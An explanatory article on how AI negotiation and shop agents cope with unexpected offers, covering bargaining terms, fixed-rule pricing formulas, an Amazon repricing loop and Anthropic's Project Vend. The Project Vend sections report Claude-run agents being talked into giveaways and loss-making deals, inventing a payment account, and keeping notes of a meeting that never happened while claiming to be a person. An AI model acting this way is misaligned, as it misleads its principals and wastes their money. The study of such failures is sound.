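# How AI negotiation and shop agents handle offers they were not designed for

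## What makes an offer unanticipated

AI negotiation agents are programs that bargain over prices and terms and close deals for a person or a firm. Shop agents answer customers, quote prices and take orders. Both are already in commercial use. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites Walmart, which uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers; Alibaba's Accio, whose agents negotiate prices with suppliers; and FishBargain, which haggles for individual sellers on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu. Some agents follow rules that people wrote in advance and give the same response to the same inputs. Others leave some or all decisions to a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text that evaluates each case as it arises.

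Negotiation and shop agents both eventually receive offers that their rules, training or instructions did not provide for. For example, a customer might offer five times the asking price or want to pay in concert tickets. A few terms from the study of bargaining and one small example will help explain what can go wrong.

### The terms of a bargain

Imagine a shop that sells one product. Each item costs the shop $15 and has a list price of $20, and the owner forbids sales below $16. The owner is the *principal*, the person or firm for whom the agent bargains. The *counterparty* is the other side of the deal, which can be a person, a firm or another agent.

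A party's *reservation price* is the worst price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal. *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2017) states that the least acceptable deal should be worth at least as much, in expectation, as what the party would do after refusing. If the shop can always reorder the item for $15, a sale at $15 leaves it no better or worse off, so $15 is its reservation price. Now suppose the shop has only one left and cannot reorder. The owner thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will pay the full $20 tomorrow, and otherwise the supplier will take the item back for $15. Refusing is then worth 0.8 × $20 + 0.2 × $15 = $19, so the reservation price rises from $15 to $19 even though the list price is still $20.

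*Surplus* is what a party gains from a deal, measured from its reservation price. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test bed for language models that negotiate, uses the standard definitions. The seller gains the price minus its reservation price, the buyer gains its reservation price minus the price, and both gain zero if they fail to agree. With free reordering, the shop's reservation price is $15. If the customer would pay up to $18, a price of $17 gives the shop $2 and the customer $1. Any price from $15 to $18 leaves neither side worse off, and negotiation researchers call that range the *zone of possible agreement*. If the customer's limit is $14, there is no such zone, and the right outcome is no deal.

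The last term is the *mandate*, meaning what the principal has authorised the agent to agree to. A language model's mandate is largely its prompt, the written instructions it works from, and Liang and Xu use the word in this sense. In the shop it is "sell at $16 or more". The mandate can differ from the reservation price, either by forbidding a deal that would benefit the principal or by allowing one that would harm them. If the shop can reorder freely, a sale at $15.50 would earn the owner fifty cents, but the mandate forbids it. When only one item is left in stock, the mandate allows a sale at $17, which leaves the owner $2 worse off than waiting.

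### From message to deal in five steps

Suppose a customer writes, "Any chance you'd do 17?" Before it can make a sale, the agent has to read the offer, value it, judge who is making it, decide, and commit. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (2022) instead uses a common three-part blueprint for automated negotiators, which Baarslag and colleagues introduced in 2014: a model of the opponent, a strategy for making bids, and a condition for accepting them. The five-step version adds reading the offer and committing, the steps where agents often mishandle surprising offers.

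An agent must first be able to read an offer, and a fixed-rule agent can do so only if the offer comes in a form its designer chose, such as a number in a box or a particular keyword. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran into this limit by accident in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*. They had two small language models haggle in free text and used a keyword search to detect agreement, which counted 3 of 30 negotiations as failures. When they read the three transcripts, they found real agreements in two. In one, the agent had stated the agreed division in plain English without writing "ACCEPT"; in the other, the word was on the wrong line. A language model would probably have understood both. It would also read "Any chance you'd do 17?" as an offer of $17 for one item, but it might misread a messier sentence.

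The fixed-rule agent values the offer by subtracting $15 from $17, or just by checking that 17 is at least 16. This arithmetic is exact, but it covers only the quantities for which the designer wrote a variable. A language model can estimate the value of nearly anything a customer can describe, but its estimate may be wrong, and it may change if the same offer is reworded.

Many fixed-rule agents treat every customer alike, without assessing them. Agents with an opponent model infer the other side's preferences from the bids so far. A language model can use the whole conversation. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues had each model report every round its estimate of the other side's reservation price, urgency and general stance.

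The agent then decides whether to accept the offer. Under the 2014 blueprint, it compares the offer with what it expects to get from a bid of its own and accepts if the offer is better. Simpler agents follow a concession schedule, a plan for how fast to come down from the list price. A language model may decide while writing its reply, with no separate calculation that anyone could inspect afterwards.

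Committing turns the decision into an obligation. A fixed-rule agent commits by making an entry in the order system. A language model might call the same system, or it might just write "Deal, it's yours for $17", and whether that sentence binds the shop is a legal question as much as a technical one. Albayaydh and Zhao propose narrowing the gap between these forms of commitment with fixed message types. An acceptance must name the offer it accepts, and a checking program returns any message that breaks the protocol. The program checks only the form of the exchange, so a badly priced sale would pass if all its fields were filled in.

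One agent can combine fixed rules with a language model. In the freight system of *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), a deterministic program computes every number, and the language model, if used, only writes the wording. The terms "fixed-rule agent" and "language-model agent" are therefore best read as describing which component handles each step.

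### Four kinds of surprising offer

The simplest unanticipated offer is an extreme price, such as $1 or $100. The shop's $16 floor rejects the first and accepts the second. Accepting $100 may be right, but the rule can't distinguish a keen collector from someone using a stolen card or someone who meant to type $10. Language models are less reliable than the floor at refusing low offers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had buyer agents negotiate with seller agents and gave some buyers a budget of only 80% of the seller's cost, equivalent to $12 in the invented shop. The sellers had instructions to refuse any price below cost. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, sold at a loss in almost 18.5% of these cases. Even o4-mini, which never sold at a loss at any other budget level, occasionally did so at this one. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are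 weak evidence about current ones. The mechanism still applies, because a model under pressure can break an instruction in its prompt, while a price check in code rejects every offer below the floor.

An offer with a new term is harder to recognize because its price may look ordinary. Suppose a café wants one item a week for a year at a fixed price of $17 each, which is above the shop's $16 minimum. If the shop's cost stays at $15, the contract earns 52 × $2 = $104. If the cost rises to $20 halfway through, the shop earns $52 in the first 26 weeks and loses $78 in the last 26, for a net loss of $26 on a contract that passed its only rule. Barter is the other typical case. A customer who offers a restaurant voucher hasn't named a price, so a rule that compares prices can't be applied.

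An offer can also include an unfamiliar claim. "Your manager approved half price" is an offer of $10, but the important part is the information attached to it. A fixed-rule agent with no place for that information refuses, so nobody can manipulate it with a false claim. But the manager may really have approved the discount, because the product is being discontinued and unsold stock will be thrown away tomorrow. In that case the $15 is already spent, refusing earns nothing, and the agent has turned away $10 against its principal's wishes. *Claude’s Constitution*, in which the AI developer Anthropic describes the behaviour it wants from its Claude models, discusses this trade-off generally. Rules are predictable and make manipulation harder, but they "often fail to anticipate every situation", while judgement adapts to new situations but is less predictable. Anthropic generally favours judgement,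 but makes exceptions, including where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. A shop that honours unverified discounts looks like a fair example of that exception.

Finally, an ordinary offer may come from an unfamiliar kind of counterparty, such as another firm's purchasing program offering $17. A person whose $12 offer is refused might try twice more and leave, but a program can try thousands of wordings overnight at little cost and reuse any that works. Bargaining between programs may be new to the shop, but it is familiar to researchers. Liang and Xu mention a single competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents.

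These kinds overlap freely. The purchasing program can ask for a year's supply and say that the manager has agreed to it.

### New to whom

"Unanticipated" has three senses, and an offer can be new in one of them and familiar in the other two.

An offer can be new to the designer, the person who wrote the agent's rules or built the software around its language model. In the restaurant voucher example, the designer may be the only one who did not foresee barter. The order form has a field for a price but none for goods. Yet the owner may swap things with the neighbours every week and have told the agent it can do the same, and any language model's training data surely includes plenty of text about barter.

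It can be new relative to the training data. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) offers a clean case. The researchers trained a seller agent by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model according to the reward that its actions earn, and then tested it on a more varied pool of buyers than it had met in training. They had built that pool themselves, so nothing in it was new to the designers. The agent still earned the highest total reward. On the paper's measure of how much surplus the seller extracts, it scored 0.770, about 1.8 times the next best model in the comparison. That is encouraging, but only for this one sense of novelty. The buyers were unfamiliar and the business was still haggling over a price; it would be a stretch to infer anything about vouchers. (For an agent that consists purely of hand-written rules this sense doesn't apply, since it has no training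 data.)

An offer can also be new to the principal. A customer might ask for forty items at $16.50 each. The software has a quantity field, and bulk discounts are common in commercial writing. But the owner never considered whether the agent may sell all the stock the day before a holiday, and the mandate doesn't cover it. Better code or more training would not settle the question, because the answer depends on what the owner wants.

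### Harmful acceptance and missed gain

An agent can fail its principal in two opposite ways. *Harmful acceptance* is agreeing to a deal that leaves the principal worse off than no deal. *Missed gain* is refusing or ignoring a deal that would have benefited the principal. Selling at $16 to a customer who would have paid $18 is a poor bargain, but it is neither of these failures. Exceeding the principal's instructions is also a separate matter, because it does not always harm the principal. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to $900. If the phone was worth at most $500 to the buyer, this was a harmful acceptance. If the buyer would have been content to pay $900, the agent broke its instructions but did no harm.

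Researchers have measured both errors, mostly on offers of an expected form. Liang and Xu found that the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) lists accepting deals at a loss and walking away too easily among the known failures of general-purpose models, and attributes them to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness. Agreeableness seems to explain accepting deals at a loss better than it explains walking away.

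*TERMS-Bench* counts bad agreements and missed deals separately. It includes negotiations with no zone of possible agreement, in which the simulated counterparty never accepts a price beyond its own limit, so any agreement comes at the agent's expense. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the thirteen models, never made such an agreement, but it closed only 52% of the possible deals. The other twelve closed about 95% or more and almost never agreed when they shouldn't have. A fixed rule that gave up 30% of its remaining room with each offer did as well as any of the models on both counts, although it captured much less of the surplus than the best ones. A fixed rule ought to perform this way when every offer is a single number and its designer knew that in advance.

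With strange offers, avoiding one kind of error makes another more likely. The table shows what would result from accepting each of four such offers from the shop, under a harmless reading and a bad one.

| Offer | Harmless reading | Bad reading |
|---|---|---|
| $100 for one item | A collector wants it: +$85 | Stolen card, payment reversed: −$15 |
| One a week for a year at $17 | Cost stays at $15: +$104 | Cost rises to $20 halfway: −$26 |
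| $10, "your manager approved half price" | True, and the stock is otherwise worthless: +$10 | False: −$5 |
| $1 for one item | Damaged and bound for the bin: +$1 | Ordinary stock: −$14 |

An agent that refuses every strange offer ends at zero in both columns. It avoids the $60 of losses on the right but forgoes the $200 of gains on the left. If each offer has the same chance of being harmless, accepting all four beats refusing all four when that chance exceeds 60/260, or about 23%. The figures are invented, and different ones would move the threshold. The chance would also fall, because more people will claim unverified discounts once they learn that the shop honours them.

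An agent has options besides refusing or accepting every unanticipated offer. Sebenius separates a final "no" from a tactical one that keeps the negotiation going, and asking the $100 customer to confirm the amount takes only one message. But an owner who watches only the accounts will have trouble seeing why the agent needs these options. The accounts show a harmful acceptance as a loss but have no entry for a missed gain, since the collector buys elsewhere. An owner who corrects the agent after each recorded loss will gradually teach it to refuse.

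## Fixed rules for bargaining and pricing

Researchers built agents that bargained by formula long before language models existed. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) set out a family of formulas that later work still uses. The model grew out of software agents for British Telecom, where a sales agent might bargain with a customer-service agent over how soon it could have a quotation for a customer's network. A *negotiation decision function* takes something the agent can measure, such as the time left, and returns its next offer on one issue, such as the price. Because the formulas are explicit, it is possible to work out exactly how such an agent will respond to a strange offer.

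### Formulas for the next ask

Suppose the shop from the previous section stops posting a $20 price and lets its agent haggle. The agent opens at $30, must not go below $16 and has ten rounds. A *time-dependent* tactic sets the ask in round t like this:

price(t) = floor + (1 − (t/T)^(1/β)) × (opening − floor)

T is the last round, and β is a number the designer picks. For any β, the ask starts at $30 and reaches $16 in round 10. β determines the path between those prices. Halfway through, t/T is 0.5. With β = 1, the agent has conceded half of the $14 between opening and floor, so it asks $23.00. With β = 0.2, the exponent 1/β is 5, and 0.5 to the fifth power is about 0.03, so the agent has conceded only about 3% of the $14 and still asks $29.56. With β = 5, the exponent is 0.2, so the agent has conceded about 87% and asks $17.81.

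| Round | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | $28.60 | $21.17 |
| 5 | $29.56 | $23.00 | $17.81 |
| 7 | $27.65 | $20.20 | $16.96 |
| 9 | $21.73 | $17.40 | $16.29 |
| 10 | $16.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 |

Negotiation researchers call the slow schedules *Boulware* and the fast ones *Conceder*. An ordinary customer who will pay at most $17 gets a deal in round 7 if β is 5, but has to wait until round 10 if β is 1 or 0.2. If that customer gives up after round 8, the two slower agents miss a gain of up to $2, since the shop can reorder the item for $15.

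A *resource-dependent* tactic bases concessions on a quantity that can run short, rather than time. In one version, the agent concedes a fraction e^(−n) of its price range, where n is the number of parties now negotiating with it. With one customer, the shop's agent asks $16 + (1 − 0.368) × $14 = $24.85. With three, it asks $29.30, because it can turn to the others if one leaves.

A *behaviour-dependent* tactic imitates the counterparty. In its relative form, the agent matches the other side's last concession as a proportion. If a buyer goes from $10 to $11, the agent multiplies its own $30 ask by 10/11 and comes down to $27.27, conceding $2.73 in response to the buyer's $1. Faratin and colleagues saw this asymmetry in their simulations, where buyers unexpectedly did better than sellers. When the researchers removed the imitative tactics, the gap shrank. An absolute form avoids the asymmetry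 by matching the dollar amount, so the agent would come down to $29.

An agent can also blend tactics by taking a weighted average of their prices. If a time-based tactic gives $23, imitation gives $27 and the designer gives the time-based tactic three times the weight, the agent asks for $24. The weights can change during the negotiation, for example to move from a Boulware schedule to a Conceder one as time runs out.

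Faratin and colleagues tested nine groups of tactics by having them bargain over a price in hundreds of simulated settings. When deadlines were long, roughly linear schedules (β near 1) earned more overall than Boulware agents, which the researchers had expected to do best. Boulware agents got good prices but closed far fewer deals than the others. Linear schedules also did best under short deadlines, where Conceder agents overtook Boulware ones. The experiments covered only ordinary offers. A deal was possible in every setting, and the researchers deliberately excluded cases they called "degenerate", in which a seller's offer was so low that the buyer would accept it at once.

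### When to accept

In this model, when an agent receives an offer, it first works out the counteroffer it would send. It accepts the offer if it is at least as good for the agent as the counteroffer, and otherwise sends the counteroffer. In round 5 with β = 1, the shop's agent would accept $23 or more and answer anything lower with $23.

When a deal covers several issues, the agent needs a single score to compare offers. The designer gives each issue a range of acceptable values, a function that scores each value from 0 to 1, and a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose a shop gives price a weight of 0.7 and delivery time a weight of 0.3. A price of $16 scores 0 and $30 scores 1. Next-day delivery scores 0 and eleven days scores 1, because slow delivery is easier for the shop. An offer of $23 with eleven-day delivery then scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. An offer of $27 with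 next-day delivery scores only 0.55, so the agent prefers the $23 offer.

The main testing ground for such agents is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), held every year since 2010. In *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013) studied acceptance separately from the rest of an agent's strategy. They took three of the best agents from the first competition and replaced the part that decides when to accept with one of 102 alternatives. They tested each alternative in 2,520 three-minute negotiations, in which both sides scored zero if they failed to agree. The table shows selected results.

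| When the agent accepts | Share ending in a deal | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The offer scores at least 0.9 | 36% | 0.343 |
| The offer scores at least 0.55 | 92% | 0.619 |
| 95% of the time has passed, whatever the offer | 100% | 0.648 |
| The offer is at least as good as the agent's next bid | 81% | 0.683 |
| As in the row above, or the offer beats all recent ones and only 2% of the time is left | 100% | 0.762 |

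The demanding test in the top row rarely produces a deal, though the deals it does produce are excellent. Comparing the offer with the agent's own next bid does better but still loses about a fifth of the deals, because some agents won't concede even at the deadline. The winning test handles this by settling for the best of the counterparty's recent offers.

This ranking may not carry over to a shop, because no outcome in these negotiations scored below zero, so any deal was at least as good as none. Accepting any offer near the deadline is a mediocre policy under those conditions, but in a shop with real costs it would mean selling the product for $1 if a buyer offered that.

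ANAC also provides little evidence about offers of an unexpected form. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) explains that each ANAC negotiation problem consists of a set of issues with listed values and a private, fixed preference profile for each agent. In one problem that Baarslag and colleagues used, a buyer and a seller choose among three laptop brands, three hard disks and three monitors. Both agents have the full list of 27 possible deals before they start, and neither can propose anything outside it, such as a second-hand laptop.

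Even a simple rule can do well in such a closed setting. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports that when de Jonge tested MiCRO, a strategy with no learning and no model of its opponent, it beat the strongest entrants from four editions of ANAC by exploiting regularities in the negotiation problems. The organisers have since made the task harder with sequences of linked deals and more complex supply chains, and they expect a planned league against human negotiators to bring in language models and deception (*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, 2026).

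### Surprising offers under the formulas

The best thing about these formulas is that they provably prevent sales below $16, whatever the customer writes, if the agent accepts only prices at or above its next ask. The fraction (t/T)^(1/β) is always between 0 and 1, so a time-dependent ask is always between $16 and $30. Faratin and colleagues limit imitative asks to the same range. A weighted average of these asks is therefore also at least $16. If the floor is no lower than the reservation price and only price matters, harmful acceptance is impossible.

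Limiting scores to a fixed range can break this guarantee. In eight of the nine agents that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues built to bargain over freight prices, the code converts prices to a scale from 0 (the worst acceptable deal) to 1 (the target), then raises any score below 0 to 0 and lowers any score above 1 to 1. On such a scale, $1 and $16 both score 0. The shop's own ask in round 10 is $16, so an agent that compared only the scores would rate a $1 offer "at least as good" and accept it. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues prevent this with a separate check that allows an agent to accept only prices within its own limits, and the shop needs the same check on the price in dollars.

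With that check in place, the agent always refuses an offer of $1. But a very low offer can still hurt the shop if the agent uses relative imitation. Suppose a customer opens at $1 and then offers $2. The customer has doubled the bid, so the agent halves its $30 ask to $15, which the floor raises to $16. The floor prevents a loss, but the customer has got the lowest price the shop allows by adding one dollar to an absurd bid.

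At the other extreme, the agent accepts $100 in any round, because $100 is more than even its opening ask. Baarslag and colleagues consider this a useful feature of a fixed threshold, which can catch "an unexpectedly good offer or a mistake by the opponent". In a competition, the agent keeps the profit from an opponent's mistake, but a shop may have to refund a customer who meant to type $10. In the Quoine cryptocurrency trading case, Singapore's courts considered whether a seller can keep such a windfall.

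New terms cause a different problem, because a term missing from the scoring function has, in effect, a weight of zero. The offer of $23 with eleven days to deliver scored 0.65, and it still scores 0.65 if the customer adds "and you'll take it back within a year" or "and I'll recommend you to my 5,000 subscribers". If the software can read the message at all, the agent may grant the return right without charging for it, or reject a slightly low price even though the publicity would have been worth more than the shortfall.

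Designers can reduce this problem by listing more terms. The British Telecom agents negotiated over a contract with fields for its duration, the number of times the client could use the service, the price per use, and the penalty for a breach. An agent with fields like these could at least represent the café's year-long order. But someone would still have to think beforehand of the risk that the shop's costs rise during the year, and give the agent a rule for it.

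An agent with fixed rules can accept barter only if its designer has listed the goods. If restaurant vouchers are listed at $18 each, the agent can accept one like any other payment. But unlisted items can also be valuable. Faratin and colleagues mention pay talks in which a police union and a city hall discovered that both wanted the police commissioner fired, and quickly agreed on it. In the formal model, the agents settle which issues to negotiate before they exchange any offers, so two agents that had started with only wages could not have found that agreement.

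A buyer may also make a claim, such as "your manager approved half price". The agent compares the $10 offer with its asking price and refuses, whether or not the claim is true. If the manager did approve it because the shop is about to throw the stock away, the reservation price has dropped to zero and the agent's floor is out of date.

An outdated floor can also be too low. Suppose the supplier raises its price to $20 and nobody updates the software. Every sale between $16 and $20 now loses money, even though the agent is following its rule. A customer who waits until round 10 can buy at $16, and the shop loses $4 on each such sale. The loss comes from a change in the shop's costs, which the formula takes as given, and not from any unusual offer.

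Finally, an unfamiliar kind of counterparty can exploit rules that never change. A purchasing program that bargains with the shop a few times will find that the ask always falls to $16 in the last round. It can then wait for that price every time, even if it would have paid $30, and the shop earns only $1 on each item. A competitor could exploit the resource-dependent tactic by opening ten negotiations and leaving them idle. The agent would count ten interested customers and keep its ask close to $30, so real customers would buy elsewhere.

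### Two pricing rules and a book about flies

In the spring of 2011, two booksellers on Amazon showed what can happen when one fixed pricing rule interacts with another. The biologist Michael Eisen describes the case in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A member of his laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91.

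Eisen watched the prices for the next week or so and worked out both rules. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives the rates as 99.83% and 127%.

Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have a copy. It had far better customer ratings, so some buyers might pay it extra, and it could then buy the book from profnath and keep the difference. That only works if bordeebook's price stays well above profnath's.

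The two rules multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268 in every round. A price of $100 becomes about $127 after one round, $161 after two and over $1,000 after ten. Neither rule caps the price. Two sellers who each price at a fixed multiple of the other will push prices up without limit if the product of the multiples is above 1, and down towards zero if it is below 1. With bordeebook at 1.270589, profnath would have had to charge less than about 78.7% of its rival's price to stop the climb.

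Eisen's figures fit this arithmetic closely. Early in his observations, bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at a factor of 1.2684 would bring it to about $23.7 million, and it peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's price. If the sellers had started from that level and repriced once a day, they would have needed about 51 days to reach the peak, so the error may have gone unnoticed for seven weeks.

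Neither seller's program accepted a bad deal. If anyone wanted a new copy for around $100, both sellers missed the sale, and neither would have seen anything unusual in its accounts. Eisen points out that the programs had no "sanity check" on their prices. A maximum price or a comparison with the used copies on the same page would have been enough. A minimum price would not have helped, because the price was rising.

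A price floor matters when rules push prices down. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a *Financial Times* report that Amazon sellers could use outside software to keep their prices, for example, always $1 below their rivals'. Two sellers with that rule would undercut each other by a dollar at a time until one of them reached a floor or they were giving the product away.

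### The case for rules

After all this, it may seem odd that anyone would leave a sale to a formula. But the Amazon story also shows what is good about formulas. From a few days of public prices, an outsider with no access to either program worked out exactly what both of them were doing and could say what they would do next. Once someone changed one price, the problem went away overnight. (Eisen admits that he and his colleagues also started to think about how to exploit this predictability, so it has a price.)

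A shop owner can go further than Eisen, because the owner has the code. Testing all 10,000 prices from one cent to $100 in each of the ten rounds takes 100,000 tests, which a computer can finish almost immediately. The owner would then have a complete list of the single prices that the agent accepts when it follows the clock. Nobody can make such a list for a language model that reads free text, because there is no limit to the messages a customer could write. The owner's list covers only one offer at a time, so it would not have exposed the Amazon loop, which needed two programs and many rounds.

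Fixed rules are also hard to influence with words, and a formula that takes only numbers as input can't be influenced by them at all. A customer can plead, threaten or claim to be related to the owner, and the ask in round 5 is still $23. Language models have been less steady. Albayaydh and Zhao cite work from 2024 in which models often accepted offers that were worse than an available alternative. Current models are much stronger, so I wouldn't rely on the rates from that work.

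When only the price is at stake, programs built for the task can also bargain better than a language model. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues entered nine language models in their freight tournament and compared each with the two strongest specialised programs. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. Both programs are more sophisticated than the formulas above, since one calculates which price has the best expected result and the other learned to imitate a stronger negotiator. The largest language model had 72 billion parameters and all nine ran on a single workstation, so the results are weak evidence about the best commercial models. Language models can also be too slow, whereas a formula answers at once. A 70-billion-parameter model ended up with a trading partner in only 2.5% of negotiations because its replies kept exceeding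 the 90-second limit.

The strongest objection to a fixed rule is that it also rejects customers who are right. If the manager really has approved half price, the customer can't get the discount by saying so. But the shop may not need an agent that can judge such claims. If the manager marks the stock as discontinued in the shop's database and the program calculates its price floor from that record, the floor falls to zero and the agent can accept $10 without relying on what the customer says. This works for every change that someone has thought to record. It doesn't work for the restaurant voucher, because the database has no field for it, so a designer has to choose between refusing the offer and letting something other than a formula judge it.

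## A language model as shopkeeper

A shop can also let a language model judge offers that no formula covers. The best-documented attempt is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Customers could ask for almost anything, and Claude decided what to stock, what to charge and how to reply. It handled requests that a formula could not have processed, but lost money on many of them and passed up at least one very profitable offer.

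### The shop and its tools

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. According to Anthropic, the model had to manage the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, and it could sell things other than snacks and drinks.

Claudius could search the web for products and change prices at the checkout. It talked to its customers, Anthropic employees, on the workplace messaging service Slack. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking people to restock the shelves, but the emails didn't reach anyone outside the experiment. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model.

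The history of messages and sales grew too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius kept notes, such as its balance and expected cash flow, to look up later. It had to find the right note and then act on it, whereas a fixed-rule agent applies the floor price in its code to every offer.

### A $100 offer and cheap metal cubes

One customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. The shop could have made $85, less any delivery cost. The offer was worth pursuing even though the customer may have been joking. If nobody else would have bought the drinks, ordering them risked $15 for a chance at $100, which would have made money on average if the customer was more than 15% likely to go through with the purchase. Claudius could also have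 asked for the money first.

The model missed a chance to profit. Its reply would have suited a suggestion about what to stock, so it may not have recognised the message as an offer to buy. If it did, it misjudged the value of the offer, since a web search would have found the $15 price.

Claudius made the opposite error with metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and colleagues began ordering cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost and sold many at a loss. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes, which it then sold for less than it had paid.

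Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, which other people then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Giving away a cube is clearly a harmful acceptance, but a discount that keeps the price above cost is just a poorer bargain. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off. In the invented shop from the first section, that discount would cut the $20 list price to $15, exactly what the item costs to reorder. When an employee pointed out that Anthropic employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

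That reversal does not fit neatly into the five steps, which describe how an agent handles a single offer. Claudius had made a sensible decision about all future offers and then failed to keep to it. If a programmer deletes a discount from a fixed-rule agent, the discount stays deleted until somebody restores it. For Claudius, the new policy was probably one more piece of text, which a customer's good story could outweigh. Its notes weren't fully reliable either. At the end of March 2025, during an episode in which the model claimed to be a person in a blue blazer, they recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened.

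| What Claudius did | Error | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Noted the $100 offer for Irn-Bru and did nothing | Missed gain | Reading or valuing |
| Priced metal cubes below cost | Harmful acceptance | Valuing |
| Gave goods away on request | Harmful acceptance | Deciding |
| Gave discounts that left the price above cost | Neither | Deciding |
| Dropped its discount codes, then resumed them | Harmful acceptance wherever the price fell below cost | Deciding, because the new policy did not last |
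| Told customers to pay into an account that it had invented | Neither | Committing |

Claudius responded well to some surprising requests that none of the formulas in the previous section could have handled. When someone asked for the Dutch chocolate milk Chocomel, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It adopted a customer's suggestion to sell special items by pre-order. It also refused orders for sensitive goods and requests for dangerous instructions.

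Anthropic's employees began trying to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. A single free tungsten cube is enough to show that the model could be too generous, but the number of giveaways is a poor guide to what an ordinary shop would lose, because most customers wouldn't test the agent this way.

### Anything for a dollar

Andon Labs also ran machines in other companies' offices. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven machines, six language models and more than 500 users. Sales came to over $14,000, but none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help.

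In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" and priced everything at $1. A customer who wanted nothing in stock asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer asked to buy a thousand of these credits, worth $50,000, for $1,000. The agent agreed, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000.

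The agent also accepted special orders at the Happy Hour price, including one for a Tesla Cybertruck. By its own count, the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. After someone asked whether the sale was financially viable, the agent urgently asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

This agent would order anything a customer named, so its losses from a $1 sale weren't limited to the stock on its shelves, as they would be in a shop with a fixed list of products.

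### Price checks and a supervisor

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the setup and used Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic did not train either model for shopkeeping or add defences against manipulation.

Several of the changes addressed the first phase's mistakes. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item in stock. It also got a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before placing an order. Collecting payment first would have removed most of the risk from the Irn-Bru offer. Claudius still needed a person to make purchases, because Anthropic did not give it access to a payment system.

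Anthropic also instructed Claudius, in its prompt, to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the changes that helped most. The check leaves the decision to the model but makes it collect the relevant facts first, so it works for tungsten cubes and for products nobody anticipated.

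The supervisor was a second agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive, set sales targets and received reports from Claudius. In one message, it required its own approval for all financial decisions and banned any price with a margin under 50%, so an item bought for $15 had to sell for at least $30.

After the supervisor, Seymour Cash, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A full refund costs the shop as much as five 20% discounts on the same item, so the shop could have given fewer discounts and still lost more money through leniency. Anthropic suggests that the business may have become profitable despite having Seymour Cash as chief executive.

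Anthropic's explanation is that Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. The two agents sometimes chatted all night and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". A third agent, which designed and sold branded clothing and other merchandise, was more successful. Anthropic credits this partly to a clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. The merchandise agent even made money on some tungsten cubes, helped by a machine Andon Labs bought to engrave logos on them.

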